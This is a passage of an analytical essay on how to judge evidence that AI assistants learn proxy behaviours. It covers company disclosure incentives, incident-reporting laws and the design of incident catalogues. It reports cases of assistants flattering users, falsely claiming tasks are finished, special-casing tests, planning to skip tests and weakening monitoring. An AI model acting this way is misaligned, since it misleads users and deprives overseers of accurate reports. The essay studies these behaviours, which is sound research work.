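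A model could still be showing proxy behaviour even if it acts much the same when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can learn a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. Such a habit might persist whatever the model believes about the grader. Flattery could be such a habit.

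### The least evidence for a learned proxy

Calling a reported act a learned proxy should require at least a full log showing that the assistant satisfied the stand-in but not the user's need. The behaviour should also recur across runs and in a second harness whose instructions are known, with a control that makes an honest mistake unlikely. Finally, there must be evidence connecting the behaviour to the reward, such as a record of scores that favoured it, a change in behaviour after training with a different reward, or a grader gap on the behaviour itself.

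Outsiders can often meet all of these conditions except the last, which is to link the behaviour to the reward. They can say that a model reliably overstates its work, but the habit might have come from human writing or from another model's replies, as some sycophancy apparently does. Evidence of the link usually has to come from the developer, unless the model is open enough for others to retrain.

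OpenAI's goblin investigation comes close to this standard, but the company's account of GPT-4o's flattery does not. Smyth and colleagues present strong evidence that false claims recur, but they don't directly link them to a reward. The database log shows that the agent reported a fix that didn't work, but not why.

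## Whether company incentives make self-reports unreliable

Usually only the developer can trace a behaviour to a reward, and the developer also sells the assistant. A company gains customers and investors if its models look honest, so critics give little weight to the figures it publishes about them. But AI companies also keep publishing things that embarrass them. OpenAI admitted that it had launched a flattering version of GPT-4o without testing for flattery, and Anthropic rated a competitor's model as good as or better than its own.

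Drug companies have the same conflict of interest as AI companies, and their much longer record suggests that missing figures are a bigger concern than false ones.

### When to believe an admission

A reassurance is weak evidence because a company would probably offer it whether or not it was true. If a company would report "no serious problems" 95% of the time when its model was sound and 60% of the time when it wasn't, that report should raise the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only about 61%. If the company would admit to a serious fault 20% of the time when there was one and 1% of the time, by mistake, when there wasn't, an admission should raise the probability of a fault from 50% to about 95%.

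Those percentages are invented, and an admission is this persuasive only if it hurts the company. Some of the worst figures in system cards do little harm. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's very high failure rate on the broken-search test beside its successor's very low one, so the bad figure helped to sell the new model. OpenAI was more candid when it reported how often its new always-on agents exceeded their limits in long sessions, because it had no better product to compare them with.

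A company also loses little by admitting what is already public. Users had been posting examples of GPT-4o's flattery for days by the time OpenAI explained it. OpenAI's admission that its launch tests had not covered sycophancy was more valuable, because users could not have learned that from the model's responses.

### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have argued that companies can be expected to disclose even unflattering facts voluntarily. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom described buyers who assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

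Suppose four companies sell coding agents that falsely report 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of their tasks as finished. Each company knows its own rate and can publish it in a form that customers can check. Customers know the four rates, but not which company has which.

If nobody publishes, customers assume an average of 2.5% for every company. The companies at 1% and 2% can look better by publishing. Customers then know that the two silent companies have rates of 3% and 4%, but not which is which, so they assume 3.5% for each. The 3% company now gains by publishing too. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers correctly assume that its rate is 4%. Economists call this process unravelling.

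This argument holds only if publishing has almost no downside. If the downside were as bad as looking 0.6 percentage points worse, the 3% company would stay silent, because publishing would make it look only half a point better. For an AI developer, the downside might include showing competitors how it tests its models.

### Why it often isn't

The argument also fails if customers can't tell whether a company has measured its rate. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers are reluctant to release information that would affect their share price but wouldn't help competitors. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Dye's answer is that managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no news.

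Suppose there are eight companies, two at each of the four rates, and only one in each pair has measured its rate. The four that haven't measured have nothing to publish. If the measured companies at 3% and 4% also stay silent, the six silent companies have an average rate of about 2.8%:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.8

The company that measured 3% would now look worse if it published than if it stayed silent, so it doesn't publish, and unravelling stops there. The company that measured 4% gains even more from silence.

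Unlike the companies in this example, real companies choose whether to measure, and one that suspects bad news can avoid the problem by not measuring. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites earlier work suggesting that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

Leaving a test out of a system card is more suspicious when the company had promised to run it. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o episode, but the alignment section of GPT-6 Astra's card doesn't include a dedicated one. OpenAI may have made the check part of a broader test.

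Unravelling also works only if customers can compare companies' figures. If the 4% company tests its agent on easy tasks and gets 2%, while the 2% company uses hard tasks and gets 4%, both can publish accurate results and customers will prefer the worse agent. Once customers realise this, they will discount everyone's figures, and a good company will have less reason to publish.

Even when companies certainly know their rates and can't misstate them, people tend to trust silence too much. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers but often withheld middling ones. Withholding them paid off because receivers guessed too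 high when they heard nothing.

Receivers improved when they learned the true number after every round. They improved much more slowly when feedback was less direct, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when each player also kept the same role throughout. AI companies and their customers don't swap roles either, and customers who never see an assistant's flattery rate get no feedback on their guesses about it.

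### Where companies can choose

A company can give a misleading impression without publishing anything false. The table below gives an example of each choice that can affect the public record and an innocent reason for it.

| Choice | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025 | It expected its other checks to be enough |
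| Which result to print | OpenAI reported a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" but not how common the word had been | The rise was what it wanted to explain |
| When to publish | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later | It regarded the release as experimental |
| What to call the behaviour | Anthropic described code written only to pass particular tests as "special-casing", where a critic might have said "cheating" | The term describes exactly what the code does |
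| Whether to issue a card | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |

None of these cases proves that a company was hiding something. In the special-casing example, Anthropic openly attributed the behaviour to reward hacking. But the innocent reasons are hard to check, and a company that was hiding something could give the same ones.

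The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 looks worse in hindsight, because when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, it named GPT-4.1 among those most prone to severe sycophancy. A card might not have warned anyone, since OpenAI wasn't yet testing for sycophancy at launch, but without one outsiders couldn't see which tests were missing.

### What happened with drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, covered 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall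 conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often than in independent studies.

The usual signs of poor method did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most measures of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader checking a sponsored study for obvious flaws would therefore often have found none.

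Drugs might do better in trials funded by their manufacturers because manufacturers pay for trials of better drugs. To rule this out, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

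Across the drugs Oostrom studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Differences in dose, trial length or patients explained little of this gap. Most of it came from publication bias, as trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank.

The same thing could happen with a system card. If a developer ran twenty honesty tests and published only the twelve best results, the card would be misleading even though its figures were accurate. An auditor who reran those twelve tests would confirm all the published results.

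Trial registration was meant to expose such gaps. Researchers enter a trial in a public registry before it begins and state which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. From 2005, leading medical journals required this for publication. Oostrom found that the sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller afterwards, though other rules and habits changed in the same period.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much larger change across 55 large heart-disease trials supported by an American public health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered before publication, only two did. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without a declared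 main outcome the researchers could have presented almost half of the trials as successes.

This is good evidence about the effect of being free to choose which result to report afterwards, but not about commercial incentives, because the funding was mainly public. It suggests that academics and auditors, like companies, should name their tests in advance.

Registration doesn't always make such a difference. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. But Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a suspicious jump in the number of unregistered drug trials with results just past the threshold for statistical significance. Registration probably helps, but it is hard to say how much.

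AI companies could do something similar by listing their launch tests before running them. OpenAI came close when it registered predictions in advance for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A public list would also weaken Dye's objection, because readers would know which companies had measured a behaviour without reporting the results.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on harms, which matter most here because an assistant's rate of flattery is more like a drug's side effect than its benefit. Cochrane found no clear difference in how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The estimated ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93.

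Drug researchers have standard outcome measures, such as depression scales, and a drug stays the same molecule for decades. AI companies invent many of their own measures and replace their models every few months, so they have more freedom to choose what to measure, and outsiders have less time to repeat the tests. But anyone with a subscription can test a chatbot in an afternoon, while a late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average. This makes it riskier for an AI company to publish a misleading figure that outsiders can check.

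### The penalty on candour

Suppose one company has 200 incidents in a year and publishes 40, while another has 600 and publishes 10. The second company has three times as many incidents, but anyone who counts only the published ones will conclude that the first is four times as bad.

Something like this could happen to Anthropic, whose system cards supply nearly half of the agent incidents on METR's list. Critics can also use a company's admission against it, as Georgetown Law did with OpenAI's admission about its launch tests. The criticism was fair, but a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have left the admission out of its post.

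Jin and colleagues mention a theory that a company may withhold a favourable figure because publishing it would make it harder to justify withholding a worse one later. For example, a developer that reports a low flattery rate for one model will face questions if the next model's card omits the rate.

Still, companies publish bad news more often than the simplest theories predict. Smith suggests several reasons, including that managers want a reputation for being forthcoming and risk a lawsuit if they withhold something. AI companies also have staff who talk to reporters and users who post screenshots, so a company that expects a problem to come out may prefer to describe it first. This incentive is stronger for problems users are likely to report, such as an agent deleting files, than for ones they enjoy, such as flattery.

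Scoring companies on disclosure instead of incidents avoids the penalty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual ranking, gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Stanford University (2025) groups 13 companies into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. If customers punished silence as harshly as the unravelling argument assumes, the lowest-scoring companies would have a strong reason to disclose more.

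The fall is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 edition changed the original criteria for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also reports steep drops for companies already in the ranking, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

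The index is a poor guide to proxy behaviour. IBM scored highest, though few people use an IBM chatbot. The index awards points on topics ranging from training data to economic impact, so a company could score well without publishing how often its assistant flatters users or falsely claims to have finished a task.

### What companies have to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

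The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines on about the same scale as Illinois's audit law. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

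Ordinary flattery and false claims of completion fit none of these categories. An agent that tells a customer it has run tests when it hasn't is misleading the customer rather than the developer. A model that hides code changes from its grader during training is closer to the fourth category, but it would count only if the developer also saw a greater risk of catastrophe in that behaviour.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). This limits their freedom to release a model without a system card, but they can still leave out whether the model flatters users.

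New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as bringing the act closer to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo from the governor under which the 72 hours start only once a company has determined that such an incident occurred, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time.

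Members of the public will be able to report incidents in New York as well. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Even if flattery qualified as an incident, these reports would not establish how often it occurs.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, or serious harm to property. An incident might qualify if an assistant encouraged a user's delusions and the user came to serious harm, or if an agent falsely reported that it had finished a repair and this led to major damage. Flattering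 a user's business plan or delivering untested code normally would not qualify.

California has partly reduced the penalty companies face for being candid. Incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. Companies can therefore report incidents without looking worse than their competitors in public, but readers won't learn which assistant was involved.

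## What a catalogue of proxy behaviour would need to count as evidence

The law doesn't require companies to report ordinary proxy behaviour, so anyone who wants a public record of it has to assemble one from existing sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is probably the closest to such a record so far, with 44 cases from METR's own evaluations and from developers.

### What METR's list can show

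METR included every individual incident that an AI agent found described in enough detail in public documents, but for its own evaluations it picked the most interesting cases after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes that most of the cases from public documents happened in real use.

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then decides where each incident falls within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card, so a model from another company should probably score them too. METR has published its scoring rules and prompts, so this would be fairly easy to arrange.

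None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

METR's list covers only deliberate acts. That excludes most flattery and requires METR to judge why an agent acted before including a case. For many public incidents METR had only a short description, which it says made them harder to grade and interpret.

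Readers can't use the list to rank companies either. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and only three from OpenAI's blog, but a company gets an entry for each incident it describes individually and none for writing "we occasionally observed this". The rule about detail therefore makes candid companies look even worse. It also distorts comparisons between Anthropic's models. Thirteen incidents come from the card for Mythos Preview and one from the card for Opus 4.6, which may only mean that the later card described more cases.

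### Two other catalogues

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps an older list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list began in April 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from other people's collections, and readers later sent in at least 20 more through an online form. In one example, an agent playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points.

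Krakovna checks that each example in her list is a clear hack and not just a surprising or poor solution. The cause of a hack is usually easier to establish than for a commercial assistant, because researchers know what score the agent was trained to earn. But the list doesn't count agents that learned to play the same games properly.

The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of every kind and invites submissions even from people who aren't sure an event qualifies. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its rules. Editors check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that it did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the account. They don't rule on whether every allegation is true, which is why many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

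The harm requirement would exclude most proxy behaviour. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out errors confined to testing, degraded performance, and ordinary inconvenience with no meaningful consequences. Neither special-casing found during training nor the goblins would normally qualify.

Some entries are minor. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists a case based on a single report that an agent completed a GitHub task meant to teach a new contributor. The agent may have followed the instructions exactly while defeating the task's purpose. Whether that counts as proxy behaviour depends partly on whether anyone had told the agent what the task was for.

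The database stores reports separately from incidents, as every catalogue should, so ten articles about one deleted database count as ten reports but only one incident. However, it has no dedicated fields for the assistant's instructions, the number of attempts or the number of cases in which nothing went wrong.

### What each entry should record

Many of the arguments about GPT-4o, the goblins and Claude Code depend on a fact that someone could have recorded at the time. Each catalogue entry should have at least ten fields.

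| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, time and the service that ran it | The 2025 routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but Anthropic found a peak of only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform |
| Harness and instructions | Software version, settings, standing instructions and memory | Anthropic fixed Claude Code's loss of earlier reasoning in version 2.1.101; developers who used the models directly never had the problem |
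| Full transcript | Every message, tool result and piece of visible reasoning | A cropped screenshot can hide a request for flattery |
| Number of attempts | Every try, including the ones that went well | People can retry until the assistant fails |
| How the case was found | Complaint, random sample, search or deliberate test | Complaints favour behaviour that users notice and dislike |
| Reporter and interest | Name or role, employer and any possible gain | A developer and its competitor have opposite reasons to slant an account |
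| Denominator | Number of cases in which the behaviour could have occurred, or "unknown" | A count alone gives no rate |
| Rival explanations | Each one tested, with the result | OpenAI doubted that the goblins were just an internet trend, because mentions clustered under one personality |
| Replication | Who tried, on which version, how often and with what result | Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway |
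| Later correction | Date, reason and original wording | Anthropic replaced wrong figures in a system card four months after publishing it |

Catalogues rarely record how many attempts it took to produce a case, and a screenshot doesn't show this either, although the number can change what the case means. Suppose an assistant flatters a user absurdly in 2% of replies to a certain prompt. Someone who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing unusual, but someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one absurd reply (1 − 0.98^100).

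A transcript is most useful when it includes what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left the machine unusable. The agent's commands would show what broke it. In another example, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests, which would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

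Written reasoning is less reliable as evidence if the developer has trained the model to make that reasoning look a certain way, because the model may then learn to leave out its plans. An entry should record whether the developer is known to have done this.

Few cases would have all ten fields filled in, and a catalogue that rejected the rest would be almost empty. Many users can't publish a full transcript because it contains their employer's code or details of their private lives. Krakovna's list also shows the value of simplicity, since she had spent only about ten hours on it by the time researchers were using it widely. The best compromise is to accept incomplete entries but mark every missing field "unknown", so nobody mistakes a gap for a reassuring answer.

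### A grade for each question

Each entry should have four reliability grades, one for each question people ask about proxy behaviour. A single grade would hide the most useful information, because it can be certain that a case happened even when its cause is unknown.

| Question | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Someone other than the reporter has checked a full record, or the developer has confirmed it | A detailed record that nobody else has checked | A screenshot or story of unknown origin |
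| How often? | A random sample of real use, with a checked grader or an automatic count | A rate on a stated set of test tasks | No usable denominator |
| Why? | Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and tests have ruled out the main rivals | Published evidence points to a cause, but rivals remain | An explanation without published evidence, including the model's own |
| Is it becoming more common? | The same measure, repeated on comparable samples | Dated records that don't rule out changes in use or reporting | One date, or raw counts of complaints |

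The next table applies these grades to GPT-4o's flattery, the goblins, the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 and an invented viral screenshot. The screenshot shows a chatbot praising an absurd business plan, and the person who posted the screenshot doesn't answer questions.

| Case | Did it happen? | How often? | Why? | Is it becoming more common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Strong: OpenAI confirmed it | Weak: no published rate | Weak: a tentative explanation with no published measurements | Weak: no repeated measurement |
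| Goblin habit | Strong: OpenAI found it across ChatGPT's traffic | Weak: the text gives rises and shares, but no starting rate | Partial: reward scores point to a cause, but there was no controlled experiment | Strong up to April 2026: the same word count for successive models |
| Claude Code complaints | Strong: Anthropic confirmed three harmful changes | Weak: no figure for affected users or tasks | Strong for those changes; weak for the earlier decline in Vanik's logs | Partial: one developer's dated logs |
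| Viral screenshot | Weak: nobody can check the conversation | Weak | Weak | Weak |

If a strong grade scores two points, a partial grade one and a weak grade zero, the goblin case and Claude Code's three confirmed changes both total five. But the goblin case is good evidence that a reward can teach a model an unwanted habit, while the Claude Code changes are evidence of ordinary faults and product decisions. The totals alone would make the two cases look equally useful for studying proxy behaviour.

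The Claude Code case should still stay in the catalogue. If curators deleted every suspected case that turned out to have an ordinary cause, the remaining entries would make learned proxies look like the usual explanation. Keeping such cases would also show how often investigations reach each conclusion, though only for the cases someone investigated.

The weak grades for frequency aren't inevitable. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug would get a strong grade because the company could count misdirected requests automatically. Flattery is harder to count because someone has to judge each reply.

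Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid screenshots with no recoverable origin where possible, but they allow a first-hand post if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. If the person who posted the screenshot shared a link to the original conversation, the screenshot's first grade might become strong too, but the other three would stay weak, however many people had seen the post.

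Grades can also be wrong, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Two people who don't work for the developer should grade each entry separately and publish any disagreement. They should also date the grades, because a later replication or correction may change them.

### Less biased ways of finding cases

Better records can't make up for a biased choice of cases. METR selected its most interesting incidents, which is reasonable for a report on severe risks but makes dramatic behaviour look more typical than it is. METR could avoid this by publishing all the cheating solutions it found (more than 100) or a random sample of them. Before they look at any results, curators should also decide what counts as a case, how severe it must be and when to stop collecting. If they later make an exception, they should explain why in the entry.

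Random samples of real use are the best way to measure how often proxy behaviour occurs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce wrote detailed grading instructions for two kinds of misconduct and applied them to 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. It found severe attempts to weaken monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions from a public collection.

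Even 8,600 transcripts are too few to reliably detect a rare behaviour. If it occurred in one session in 10,000, a sample of that size would have a 42% chance of containing no cases.

A catalogue needs both complaints and random samples, but it should keep them separate. Complaints can reveal a behaviour that nobody knew to look for. Researchers can then define the behaviour and search a new random sample for it. They shouldn't count the original complaint when calculating the rate, since they already knew it was a positive case.

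The catalogue should also record tests in which nothing went wrong. If an agent cheats in four of 200 runs, the catalogue should include the other 196 and the instructions given in all 200. Researchers often already have these results but leave them out because they are dull.

To compare companies, METR or another auditor would have to run the same tests on every company's models, with the same number of attempts, and publish all the results. Using at least two harnesses would be better, since a harness can favour one company's models.

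Some of this depends on the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, and could run the models and analyse the training data. That would mainly improve the grades for cause, and would improve the grades for frequency only if companies also counted sessions without incidents.

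### Whether misreadings outnumber correct readings

People sometimes use catalogues like these to support the much broader claim that training will probably produce an assistant that has misread "helpful", because there are more ways to misread it than to read it correctly. The list of misreadings, such as pleasing the user, passing the tests or making work look finished, keeps growing, while there seems to be only one correct reading.

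The first part of the argument is well supported: scored training can favour several different stand-ins for what developers want, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others. Krakovna has found that her list helps make a similar point. People who hear a single example often reply that the designers could just close that loophole, but that reply is much less convincing after fifty examples.

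A catalogue of failures gives good reason not to rely on closing loopholes one at a time. But it doesn't show what share of an assistant's behaviour comes from misreadings, because it leaves out the successes. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, does what the user needed in 950, and makes ten different misreadings, five times each, in the other 50. The catalogue would list those ten misreadings. It would look the same if the assistant had made the same 50 errors in only 100 replies, although the error rate would be 50% instead of 5%.

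The number of misreadings also depends on how finely someone divides them. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4o update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Those could be five misreadings or just one, pleasing the user. The six creatures that OpenAI's models kept mentioning could be six habits or a single taste for odd creatures. Transluce counts declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing ongoing errors all as overselling. A category as broad as "earning the score without meeting the need" could cover almost everything in the catalogue.

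Correct readings can be divided into kinds, just as failures can. Helping someone debug a program takes different behaviour from helping them grieve, and an assistant could learn one without the other. If a curator splits the failures into dozens of kinds but counts all the successes as one, the catalogue will list more kinds of failure than of success, whatever the assistant does.

Even if everyone agreed on the categories, the number of them wouldn't show how likely each one is. A multiple-choice question has more wrong answers than right ones, but a good student still usually picks the right one. To estimate the chance that an assistant learns one of the possible misreadings, we would need to know how strongly training favours each of them over real helpfulness, and the catalogue doesn't include that information.

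A careful catalogue can support a more modest estimate of how incomplete its list of failure types is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next case will be of a new type is roughly the share of existing cases whose type has appeared only once. If 11 of 44 cases were the only examples of their type, there would be about a 25% chance that the next one would be new. This assumes that people keep finding and classifying cases in the same way. The estimate also covers only failures, so it can't show how common they are compared with successes.

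To estimate how often training produces a misreading, researchers would have to define the possible readings in advance, train many models under different conditions and test each one in situations where the readings lead to different behaviour. They would also need a rule for models that follow different readings in different situations, as GPT-4o may have done when it flattered people about their plans but answered factual questions properly.

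Commercial assistants are a poor sample for a catalogue of proxy behaviour because there are few of them and they aren't independent of each other. The goblin habit in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, may be a single misreading that passed between models through the training data. An experiment with hundreds of small models could avoid both problems, though its results might not apply to models as large as ChatGPT's.
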